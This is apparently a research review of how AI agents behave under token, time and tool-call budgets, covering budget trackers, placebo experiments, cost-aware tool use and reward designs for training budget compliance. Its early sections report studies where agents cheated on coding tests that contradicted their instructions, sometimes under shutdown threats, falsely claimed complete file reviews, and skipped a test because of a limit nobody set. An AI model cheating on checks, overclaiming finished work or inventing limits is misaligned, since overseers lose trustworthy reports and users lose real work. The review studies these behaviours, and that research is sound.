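Together, these findings suggest that running low on tokens could lead to cheating, but Sofroniew and colleagues didn't test that. The link between tokens and desperation rests on one transcript, and the coding tasks didn't vary a token budget. The researchers also set the strength of the vectors artificially, so a low token count might have a much weaker effect.

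A direct test would change only the number of tokens left. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a similar test that changed only a user's stated dose of Tylenol. The "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels.

### Cheating and skipped checks

Most experiments on cheating under pressure have used threats or repeated failure, not a shrinking budget. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) included time pressure, but only in written dilemmas. Seven models had to choose between an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas across all types of pressure.

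These answers were a poor predictor of what the models did. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of its runs on actual coding tasks.

Each of those tasks came with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. In the palindrome task, for example, the instructions were to ignore punctuation and capitalization, but one test required "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama" to be rejected. Some prompts added that the agent had failed repeatedly, and others threatened it with shutdown. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated.

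The planned analysis of all five models found no significant effect of pressure after correction for multiple tests. In a later, exploratory analysis of the three models that cheated, prompts about repeated failure raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the rate under the shutdown threat was 67%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that threats of punishment or replacement affected cheating less than expected in three puzzle games.

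If repeated failure does encourage cheating, it will complicate any study of agents near their limits. An agent that has spent most of its budget has often already failed several times. If it then cheats, the cause could be those failures rather than the shortage.

An agent may also skip a check because of a mistaken belief about its budget. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), a team of agents had 12 hours of computing time to train a model. In some experiments, one of the agents also applied that limit to the final testing, although nobody had set such a limit on testing. As a result, another agent saved the trained model and skipped one of the tests.

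The blog post *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* describes a small experiment that separated the stated budget from the real one. In one condition, the experimenter told Sonnet 4.5 that it had about 500 tokens left when it had plenty. It still got every task right, but on a task that asked for a plan followed by code, the plan was 35% shorter relative to the code.

The post concludes that Claude's work gets worse under token pressure, but its results don't show that believing tokens are short makes answers worse. The only group told it was short of tokens made no errors. The wrong answers came from runs with hidden caps, which cut replies off, and from long conversations in which nobody mentioned a limit. With ten runs per task, a single model and keyword-based scoring, the results are only weak evidence that the belief is harmless.

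### False claims of finished work

Agents often claim to have finished when they haven't, even with plenty of room left in their context. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems. The files always fitted in the model's context window, and the prompts applied no pressure. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

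Even so, agents failed to cover every file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The table shows results for five of the twelve models.

| Model | Covered every file | Incomplete, and said so | Incomplete, and misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 56% |
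| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 85% |

(Gemini refused three of the five scenarios, so its row covers 40 runs, compared with 100 for each of the others.)

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

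AI developers also track this problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 family (its published reports on the new models) include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours seen in coding work.

These results make it harder to blame false claims on a shortage of tokens. If an agent near its limit says it has checked every file when it hasn't, it might have said the same with 100,000 tokens to spare. Smyth and colleagues didn't vary the stated budget, so they couldn't test whether a shortage makes false claims more common. They also didn't measure how many tokens the agents believed they had left, so some agents may have been saving tokens unnecessarily.

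### Stopping early, filling the allowance and running over

Agents can also leave much of a budget unused. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, the agent planning the work scheduled 10 of the 12 available hours, but the experiments took less than 5. The experiments may have run faster than planned without any agent checking how much time was left for more, so the unused time doesn't necessarily mean the agents were worried about running out.

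Other agents use the whole allowance whether or not it helps. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a source that kept returning useless results. Agents that knew they had eight actions typically answered on the eighth. When the experimenters doubled the budget, the agents answered on the sixteenth, after roughly twice as many calls to the failing source, and were no more successful. Because this experiment varied the stated budget, it shows that the agents used the number to decide when to stop, even though the results had already given them reason to stop sooner.

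Some agents run out of budget despite clear warnings. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asks agents to turn their own abilities into something that can do a task far more cheaply. The agents had tools for tracking their budget, and their instructions said that the harness would end the run at the limit. Of 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, and 8 of those ended without the required output file. Those eight runs came from five models, and four of them were by GPT-5.6 Sol.

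In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned "keeping an eye on the budget" in its reasoning. It then started a script that labelled thousands of samples by calling a model for each one, and the budget soon ran out. If a script labels 3,000 samples at 500 tokens each, it uses 1.5 million tokens in what looks to the agent like a single step. A token count that updates after each step would arrive too late, so the agent has to estimate how many tokens the script will use before starting it.

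## Does telling an agent its budget improve the result?

Telling an agent its budget improved its results in one of the two main studies but not in the other. In the first, web-search agents answered more questions correctly when shown a running count of their tool calls. In the second, a coding agent with a token cap did no better when given a sentence stating the cap than when given an unrelated sentence. The most likely reason for the difference is that the search agents could choose how widely to search and when to answer, whereas the coding agent could only rewrite its program until it succeeded or ran out of tokens.

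Many tests give the agent other help besides its budget figure, such as advice on pacing or software that blocks calls that would exceed the budget. This help often accounts for more of the improvement than the figure does.

### A running count for search agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested the Budget Tracker, the prompt add-on mentioned earlier. Their agents had one tool for searching the web and another for opening pages, each with its own cap. After every tool result, the tracker shows how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. It also puts a spending guide in the prompt:

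| Budget left | Searches | Pages to open |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied queries at once | Up to 2 or 3 |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 precise queries | 1 or 2 |
| 10% to 30% | 1 focused query | 1 at most |
| Under 10% | 1 cheap query, only if essential | 1, only if essential |

An agent with the tracker therefore gets both a count and a strategy for using it. The comparison agent gets neither.

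The next table shows accuracy without and with the tracker, averaged over three runs with 100 calls allowed per tool. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, and HLE-Search contains 200 expert-level questions that require searching.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% → 14.6% | 31.5% → 32.9% | 20.5% → 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% → 10.7% | 26.5% → 28.7% | 14.7% → 17.3% |
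| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% → 14.0% | 29.1% → 31.1% | 20.5% → 23.0% |

Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but chance alone would rarely raise all nine scores.

Liu and colleagues also varied the cap for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp:

| Calls allowed per tool | Tracker | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
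| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Gemini with the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool was as accurate as Gemini with no tracker and a limit of 100, at about two-thirds of the cost. When the limit was 10 in both cases, Gemini opened nearly twice as many pages with the tracker as without it, and cost 31% more. So as well as helping the agent spend less for the same accuracy, the tracker got it to use more of a small budget.

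Noise could account for much of the tracker's 2.0-point accuracy gain at the cap of 100 searches. In the table, raising the cap from 30 to 100 without the tracker added 2.1 points, even though the agent made only half a search more per question on average. Part of that gain may be real, because the agent had used all 30 searches on 9% of questions, but much of it could also be noise.

Liu and colleagues argue that agents without the tracker stop improving because they don't know they have calls left, but agents can leave calls unused for other reasons. The agent in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which answers questions from linked data, is told its budget at the start and gets a warning when about 80% is gone. Its accuracy rose sharply between 10 and 30 calls and then levelled off, because it typically needed only 11 to 13 turns. In *AgentIdeaBench*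 (2026), a test of scientific idea generation, five open models used only 21% to 38% of a 20-call budget. The share of the budget a model used was unrelated to whether a larger budget improved its score.

### Larger gains in coding and customer service

The tracker's largest effect was in coding. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. With a cap of 50 tool calls, the model resolved 36.8% of them without the tracker and 55.4% with it, while making almost the same number of calls (46.0 and 45.7). Ten extra calls without the tracker raised the figure to 53.2%, slightly less than adding the tracker did.

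The agents may simply have submitted their work in time more often. Ma and colleagues added their command count to the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, because of missing submissions. Liu and colleagues don't report how many runs ended without a submission, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

The results of their customer-service test are harder to explain. The test used 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to resolve requests. With a cap of 10 calls, the tracker raised the average success rate from 47.8% to 55.5%. With a cap of 50, agents used fewer than 7 calls on average, so the cap can hardly have mattered. The tracker still raised the average success rate from 59.0% to 63.2%, and the share of tasks solved in all four attempts from 26.3% to 36.0%.

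Better rationing can't explain an improvement when the agent has more than 40 calls to spare. Knowing that plenty of calls remained may have made the agent more thorough, or the added instructions may have helped regardless of the number in them.

### What BATS adds to the count

Liu and colleagues built a larger system, BATS, on top of the tracker. Its planning module sorts a question's clues into those that can suggest candidate answers and those that can check them. For example, it might start with a person's profession and save a narrow biographical detail for checking. The agent keeps a branching checklist that records which steps succeeded or failed and how many calls each used. Failed steps stay on the list so the agent doesn't repeat them.

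When the agent proposes an answer, a verification module checks it against every clue. Based on this check and the remaining budget, the module either accepts the answer or has the agent continue or abandon its current approach. If the agent continues or changes approach, a summary of what it has learned replaces the old history. BATS can also start over after a verified answer and keep making attempts until the budget runs out. Another model then picks the best verified answer.

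The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp show how much each layer contributes:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 12.6% |
| With the tracker | 14.6% |
| With planning and verification, stopping at the first verified answer | 18.7% |
| With further attempts until the budget runs out | 24.6% |

The tracker accounts for 2 of the 12 points gained, and the planning, checking and repeated attempts account for the other 10. The full version made about 87 searches and cost about $1.10 per question, compared with 14 searches and 10 cents for the ordinary agent.

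A fairer comparison is with an ordinary agent that attempts each question many times and takes a majority vote. On a sample of 200 questions, BATS was more accurate than this agent at every budget, so its modules make better use of extra calls than repetition does. But Liu and colleagues removed modules without ever hiding the budget from the remaining ones, so their results don't show whether planning and verification work better when given the budget.

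### A placebo for the budget sentence

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* separates the effect of a budget cap from the effect of knowing about it. In the main experiment, a compressed version of the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B tried to fix 136 short Python programs with bugs, four times each in every condition. At each turn, the model submitted a complete program and learned only how many hidden tests it passed.

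The experimenters set the main cap at 1,532 tokens, enough for roughly two attempts. They compared five conditions:

| Condition | Added sentence | Cap enforced | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | No | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Information only | States the budget | No | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Silent cap | None | Yes | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Placebo | Unrelated | Yes | 60.7% | 992 |
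| Announced cap | States the budget | Yes | 57.9% | 1,053 |

(The two conditions without an enforced cap still had a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens.)

Any extra sentence can change what a language model writes, whatever the sentence means. The placebo controls for this with a sentence of similar length that describes the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations".

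Enforcing the cap lowered the share of solved tasks by 20.0 percentage points but cut the tokens used per solved task by a factor of about twelve. Compared with the placebo, announcing the cap changed the share of solved tasks by −2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7), so a benefit of even one point is unlikely for this model and these tasks.

The placebo did 7.2 points better than the silent cap. If the experimenters had compared only the announced and silent caps, they would have found a 4.4-point gain and might have credited it to budget awareness. The information-only condition beat the baseline by 2.9 points, but it had no placebo of its own.

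The placebo suggests to the model that someone is evaluating it, so it isn't entirely neutral. The experimenters tested only one placebo sentence, so they can't tell whether any sentence would have helped as much.

Announcing the budget didn't help under a tighter cap or with different wording. With a cap of about one attempt, the model solved 4.2 percentage points fewer tasks when told the cap than when given the placebo (95% interval −8.1 to −0.2). Telling the model to plan its work, or warning it that the attempt would end at the limit, didn't help either. The announced budget was also larger than the usable one, because the harness refused to start a new attempt unless it could reserve 512 tokens for the reply. Stating the usable budget instead gave a success rate of 58.7%, close to the 57.9% for the original wording.

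Agents given a countdown at every turn, the condition most like the Budget Tracker, solved 58.0% of tasks, compared with 58.7% for agents given an unrelated line at every turn. This comparison had only 138 runs per condition, while the main one had 544, so its margin of error is probably about twice as large, at around 7 points. It could easily miss a benefit as small as the 2 points in the search study.

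### Did the agent have anything to decide?

The coding agent's only useful response to a small budget was to write a shorter or more careful program. The harness tested each program automatically, so the agent couldn't lose finished work by forgetting to submit it. It had no files to explore and gained nothing by stopping early. In all three capped conditions, every run either solved the task or ran out of tokens.

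On SWE-bench, by contrast, an agent with five calls left can read another file, run the tests or submit what it has, and knowing how many calls remain can change that choice. If this explains the disagreement, disclosure should help most when a cap is tight enough to matter but still leaves room for several plans, and it should help less as the cap loosens. The coding results from Liu and colleagues fit this pattern, with a gain of 18.6 points at a cap of 50 calls and 7.0 at 70. The gain in customer service at 50 calls doesn't fit, because that cap barely mattered there.

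*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* proposes repeating the placebo experiment on large software projects, with caps of dozens of steps, as a direct test. Its authors have prepared the software.

### Calls are easier to count than tokens

The same paper suggests another explanation, which is that agents can count tool calls but can't reliably estimate tokens. If so, telling an agent its total budget should be enough when the limit is on calls or turns, but when the limit is on tokens or time, the agent should also need regular updates.

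*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) provides good evidence about time budgets. In the study, pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiated a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The simulation deducted time for each message at a speaking rate of 150 words per minute. All the agents knew the total time and how it was deducted, but only one group saw the seconds remaining at each turn.

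Agents with the updates reached a deal in 97 of 300 negotiations, compared with 12 of 300 for agents without them. The offers were about equally good in both groups, but agents with the updates had more than six times the odds of accepting an offer of the same value.

In principle, the agents without updates could have estimated the remaining time from the length of their messages, which averaged 93 words and would use up about 37 seconds each. They seem not to have done this reliably. With limits of 5 to 9 turns, which allow about as many messages as the time limits did, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. So the model could negotiate well enough, and its difficulty was with limits set in time.

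Follow-up tests partly addressed the placebo problem. Repeating the original total at every turn didn't consistently produce the same benefit as showing the time left, so an extra line about the deadline isn't enough. But urgent wording sometimes worked better than the number of seconds, so the agents may have responded partly to the wording and not just to the amount of time left.

The difficulty of counting tokens doesn't fully explain the null result in coding. With the per-turn countdown, the agent didn't have to estimate how many tokens it had left, yet there was still no visible gain. Even with a countdown, an agent may not know how many tokens its next attempt will take. That matters a lot when the budget covers only two attempts, and much less when the agent has 40 calls left and each counts as one.

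### Do stronger models benefit more?

The search study mostly used large commercial models, while the placebo experiment used a much smaller open model with replies of at most 512 tokens. If capability explains the difference in results, telling a model its budget should help more capable models more.

Results for small models give this some support. In *Timely Machine* (2026), Qwen3-8B couldn't adapt when its time budget fell by a quarter. DeepSeek V3.2 coped by using a tool to check the remaining time, and GPT-5.1 tended to answer in a single round of reasoning. The small models in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* also struggled, even though they were given a count at every turn.

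Choi, Han and Lee (2026), in *JET*, tested the Budget Tracker on two open models with 8 billion parameters each. The agents answered questions about software projects and could make up to 29 tool calls. The tracker barely changed Ministral's scores or number of calls. With the tracker, Qwen3-8B made 44% more calls on one benchmark and 31% more on the other, and its scores fell slightly, from 30.9 to 30.3 out of 50 and from 36.5 to 34.9 out of 100.

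But in Liu and colleagues' results, the gain from knowing the budget didn't rise steadily with a model's ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp but more on the other two sets of questions. Lin and colleagues also found that the best agents weren't always the best forecasters, so a stronger model won't necessarily plan better when told its budget.

### The search study had no placebo

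Some of the Budget Tracker's benefit may also have nothing to do with the budget. If so, unrelated text of the same length should produce part of the gain. The customer-service result with 50 calls makes this plausible, and the placebo's 7.2-point gain in the coding experiment is larger than any of the nine gains in the search tests. However, an extra sentence may affect Gemini very differently when the prompt is long, and a placebo effect of 18.6 points on SWE-bench seems unlikely.

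Choi and colleagues attribute Qwen's extra calls to the spending guide's advice to explore broadly while the budget is high. That was bad advice for their task, because when they forced agents to answer after each step, the scores levelled off while many agents were still exploring. The same guide may help an agent that stops too early.

Testing whether the budget information itself improves results would require at least four groups of agents under the same cap. One group would get unrelated text, one the spending guide without any numbers, one the count alone, and one the full tracker. If the guide without numbers worked as well as the full tracker, the agents would be benefiting from general advice about research. If only the groups with a count improved, the budget information would be responsible.

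### When each tool has a price

Telling an agent its budget matters more when nothing stops it from overspending. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and tools that cost 5 to 50 units per call. A solution that went over budget counted as a failure, so an agent that didn't know the prices could succeed only if it happened to stay within the limit.

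The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved within budget:

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending stated in the prompt | 30.9% | 48.5% |
| Tree search that drops unaffordable branches | 44.9% | 57.2% |
| BATS with an enforced budget | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% |

Stating the costs added 11.8 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 30.4 for GPT-5 nano, the reasoning model of the two. This effect is much larger than in the placebo experiment, but that experiment enforced the budget, while this one relied on disclosure to keep the agents within it. Even with the costs stated, GPT-4.1 mini went over budget on about a third of the tasks.

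INTENT, the researchers' own method, checks each tool call before the agent makes it. A second model simulates the rest of the agent's plan, assuming every call returns the intended result. A separate predictor estimates the probability p that each call will return that result. If the agent retries until it succeeds, a call with price c needs 1/p tries on average, so its expected cost is c/p. INTENT adds up these costs and multiplies the total by a risk factor, which the researchers set at 0.5. It allows the call if the remaining budget covers both this adjusted total and, checked separately, the price of the call itself.

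Suppose an agent with 50 units left plans a call that costs 40 and has a 40% chance of working, followed by one that costs 15 and has a 75% chance. The expected costs are 40/0.4 = 100 and 15/0.75 = 20. Half of their total is 60, which exceeds the remaining 50, so INTENT blocks the first call even though the agent could afford it. INTENT then shows the agent the projected plan and the chances of success, and the agent tries to find a cheaper route.

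Moving from stated costs to INTENT added 32.9 points for GPT-4.1 mini, nearly three times the gain from stating the costs. For GPT-5 nano, it added 27.5 points, slightly less than the gain from stating the costs. INTENT's additional gains reflect the combined effects of enforcement, forecasting and feedback. INTENT also learned from tens of thousands of past tool calls and used 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tokens as an agent without cost information. The BATS figures come from Liu, Tian and colleagues' own adaptation, which limited the number of verification steps, so they may understate the original system's performance.

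### Knowing what the money would buy

To decide whether an action is worthwhile, an agent needs to know more than how much the action will reduce its reward. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can open a box and keep whatever is inside, or first check whether a box contains the prize. Each check multiplies the prize's value by a discount factor, such as 0.5.

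Suppose the boxes have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of holding the prize. If each check halves the prize's value, the agent should open the likeliest box immediately, for an average reward of 0.6, because any check would leave at most 0.5. If each check removes only a tenth of the value, checking the boxes in order of likelihood gives an average of about 0.86. The best choice depends on both the probabilities and how much value each check removes.

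Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of puzzles when it knew the price but not the probabilities, and in 94% when it knew both. Nobody could reliably find the best strategy without the probabilities, so the 23% doesn't show that the model was bad at weighing costs. The more informative result is that the model could do the calculation when it had the probabilities, but needed to reason first. With reasoning switched off, it followed the best strategy only 20% of the time even with the probabilities.

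The gains were much smaller on more realistic tasks, where the probabilities were only estimates. Ding and colleagues had Qwen answer factual questions and decide whether to look up information first. A correct answer earned 1 point, or less after a lookup. Giving Qwen an estimate of its chance of answering correctly without a lookup raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. On a task where Qwen wrote code to read data files in unknown formats, estimates of the likely format raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.240. Without those estimates, Qwen always ran a test before its main code, regardless of the penalties for the two actions.

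### Letting the software respond to the budget

Software can also adjust to a shrinking budget without relying on the model. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a model explores several lines of research as branches of a tree and scores how promising each one is. The software then picks which branch to continue, with probability proportional to V^(1/r), where V is the branch's score and r is the fraction of the budget that remains.

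With the full budget left, a branch that scores 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.4. When only a quarter of the budget is left, the scores are raised to the fourth power, so the better branch is 2⁴ = 16 times as likely to be chosen. The search therefore shifts from exploring widely to favoring the highest-scoring branches, even if the model would ignore a countdown in its prompt.

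On four sets of questions that require several steps of research, this method with a small budget beat repeated independent attempts with four times the budget. The comparison also includes the benefits of the tree and the scoring, so it doesn't show how much the budget rule contributes by itself.

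## Can agents be trained to keep to a budget?

Training can make small agents much better at keeping to a stated budget. The best evidence comes from models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which learned to complete short tasks within limits on steps, tool calls or tokens. The results depend heavily on the reward. Rewarding only success gives an agent little reason to stay within its budget, and a very harsh penalty for exceeding the budget can make it give up on tasks it might have finished.

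### Length control in a single answer

Early work on this problem controlled the length of a single answer. *Interoception*, a 2026 Stanford course report by Singh, describes two of the first methods. In s1 (2025), software cuts off the model's reasoning at a set limit or adds the word "Wait" to keep it going. Token-budget prompting (2024) states a budget in the prompt and relies on the model to stay within it.

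*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write to the length specified in the prompt. On mathematics problems, the model's outputs closely matched the requested lengths. The version trained to match an exact length scored only about 1% below the same underlying model trained without length limits. *L1* also did much better than s1, which often cut the model off in the middle of its reasoning.

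Training can also help a model answer accurately when its reasoning is cut off. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested three versions of a model on GSM8K with five reasoning caps, from 256 to 4,096 tokens. The version trained with worked examples and then reinforcement learning was the most accurate at every cap and used about as many tokens as the original model.

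Other methods change who sets the budget or how the model learns to keep to it. In *SelfBudgeter* (2025), the model predicts a budget from the difficulty of the problem, then earns a reward for keeping to it. Wen and colleagues added a length-aware reward to the control tokens described earlier. *LACONIC* (2026) adjusts a length penalty during training until the average answer length fits a fixed budget. It kept the average close to budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but many answers can exceed a budget even when the average meets it. If half the answers take 1,000 tokens and half take 2,000, the average is 1,500, yet a cap of 1,500 would cut off half of them.

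### One budget for many turns

An agent has to divide one allowance among many steps without knowing what each will return, whereas a model writing a single answer only has to decide how much to write. If an agent has ten steps and uses six to read documentation, one failed command may leave too few to finish. The reward usually arrives only at the end, so it doesn't show which steps were wasteful. The best way to save also depends on which resource is limited. Putting three tool calls into one block of code uses one step instead of three, but the agent still makes three calls.

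Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), from Apple and the University of Oxford, tested whether agents can be trained to keep to a budget. Their paper, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, uses two sizes of Qwen3.5 and two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent does everyday tasks by writing Python code that controls simulated versions of apps such as Spotify and Venmo, and each block of code counts as one step. In BabyAI, the agent moves around a grid, sees only a small area in front of it, and can send several moves in one turn.

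The AppWorld agents had a budget of steps, tool calls or tokens, counting only the tokens they wrote. The BabyAI agents had a budget of turns. All of them got the running count described earlier, which also showed by how much they had exceeded the budget if they went over.

Lamb and colleagues trained each agent on six budgets. The 9B model's step budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. They chose the values by first training a model on success alone and measuring how many steps it used. Only about 1% of that model's runs took 10 steps or fewer, so meeting the tightest budget required a substantial change in behaviour.

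During training, the model attempts each task eight times with the same budget. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

### Success within budget and compliance

Lamb and colleagues report two main measures. If C is what a run costs and B is its budget, then:

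budget utility = share of runs that solve the task with C ≤ B

natural compliance = share of runs that finish with C ≤ B, solved or not, when nothing cuts them off

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with a budget of ten steps each. It solves 45 within budget, gives up on 15 within budget, solves 20 after going over, and fails 20 after going over. Its budget utility (tasks solved within budget) is 45%, its natural compliance (tasks ended within budget) is 60%, and its success rate (tasks solved at any point) is 65%. Neither high compliance nor a high success rate is enough by itself, because an agent that quit every task at the first step would have perfect compliance and a budget utility of zero, and the success rate includes tasks solved over budget.

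### How much should a late success earn?

Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 steps and solves a task in 12. Let R be 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let x be the number of steps used divided by the budget, here 1.2.

Under the Trunc reward, the environment stops the run after step 10, before the task is finished, so the agent gets 0. Gate lets the agent finish but gives 0 to any run that goes over budget. Gate-Neg gives −1 for going over, even though the agent solved the task. Linear-Mag subtracts half the relative overrun from 1, which gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9.

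The table compares this outcome with three others for the eight rewards that have a fixed formula. In the formulas, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and v is the overrun, which is x − 1 if the run went over budget and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Formula | Solved in 8 steps | Solved in 12 | Gave up after 8 | Failed after 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | R, with the run stopped at the budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
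| Gate | R if x ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R if x ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear-Mag | R − 0.5 × min(v, 1) | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2v) | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Exp-Mag | R × e⁻²ᵛ | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, x/2) | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(x − 1)) | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.60 |

Linear-Cost and Sigmoid charge for every step, including those within the budget. The others charge nothing until the agent goes over.

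Two more rewards, Rate and Dual, use a learned penalty for going over budget, with a separate value for each budget. The penalty rises when more than 5% of runs at that budget go over, and falls when fewer do. If 45% of the 9B model's runs go over a budget of 10, the penalty rises by 0.06 × (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.024 at each update that includes this budget. At that pace, it would take 21 updates to reach 0.5. Rate subtracts the learned penalty from the reward for any run that goes over. Dual caps the learned penalty at 0.5 and also subtracts the Linear-Mag penalty, so the 12-step success earns between 0.4 and 0.9.

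With a single penalty for all budgets, an agent could exceed its tight budgets and still comply on average by staying well under its generous ones. Setting a separate penalty for each budget avoids this problem.

### Which rewards worked

The untrained 9B model solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the 4B model solved 19%. These low rates probably reflect the models' skill more than their budgeting, because the environment ended every 9B run at 40 steps anyway. Token budgets give clearer evidence of poor budgeting, since the untrained 9B model finished within them in fewer than half of its runs.

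To separate budgeting from general skill, Lamb and colleagues also trained models with the same budget messages but rewarded them only for success. These models did better than the untrained ones but still often went over budget. Models trained with the best budget-based rewards beat them on both measures, though models trained with some of the weaker ones did not beat them in every setting.

The next table ranks the ten rewards by mean regret. If the best reward at some budget gives a budget utility of 60% and another reward gives 55%, the second has a regret of 5 points at that budget. Lamb and colleagues averaged regret over the budgets in each of eight settings, then over the settings.

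| Reward | Mean regret (points) | Within 2 points of the best | Best at a given budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 38.8% | 10.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 39.3% | 11.6% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 39.2% | 14.0% |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 22.9% | 7.8% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 26.0% | 16.1% |
| Rate | 7.46 | 26.0% | 3.1% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 20.5% | 6.6% |
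| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 6.5% | 3.1% |

The order near the top of the table means little, because most of these figures come from one training run per reward and setting, and repeated runs can differ a lot. When Lamb and colleagues trained the 9B model with Linear-Mag three times, the results differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets. With Sigmoid-Gate they differed by a few points, which is still more than the gap between first and sixth place. Sigmoid-Gate generally stayed ahead of Linear-Mag in these repeats, except at the loosest budgets.

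Linear-Mag's poor result makes sense given its formula. A success earns at least 0.5 no matter how late it comes, while giving up within budget earns nothing. An agent that maximizes only this reward can be expected to keep working long after its budget is gone.

Gate's good result is more surprising because it is the simplest reward and never subtracts anything. The more elaborate designs may not be worth the trouble for a developer who only wants more successes within budget.

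### Letting agents overspend in training

Gate and Trunc give identical rewards in all four cases in the first table, but Gate's mean regret is less than half of Trunc's because the two methods give the model different things to learn from.

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds in time and the other seven run over. Under Gate, the average reward is 1/8, so the successful attempt scores 0.875 above the average and each of the others 0.125 below it. Training then makes everything in the late attempts less likely, including the decision to continue after step 10. Under Trunc, the steps after step 10 never happen, so the model never sees a message that it is over budget, and it stays within budget in training whether or not it has learned to stop.

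When all eight attempts run over budget, the agent still learns nothing from Gate, because they all earn 0. Gate-Neg has the same problem, because they all earn −1. This can easily happen early in training when the budget is tight. Linear-Mag and Dual can still rank the attempts, because a 12-step success loses less than a 15-step success, and each earns more than a failure of the same length. Lamb and colleagues give this as a reason for combining the two penalties in Dual. Rate's penalty alone cancels out when every attempt in the group incurs it.

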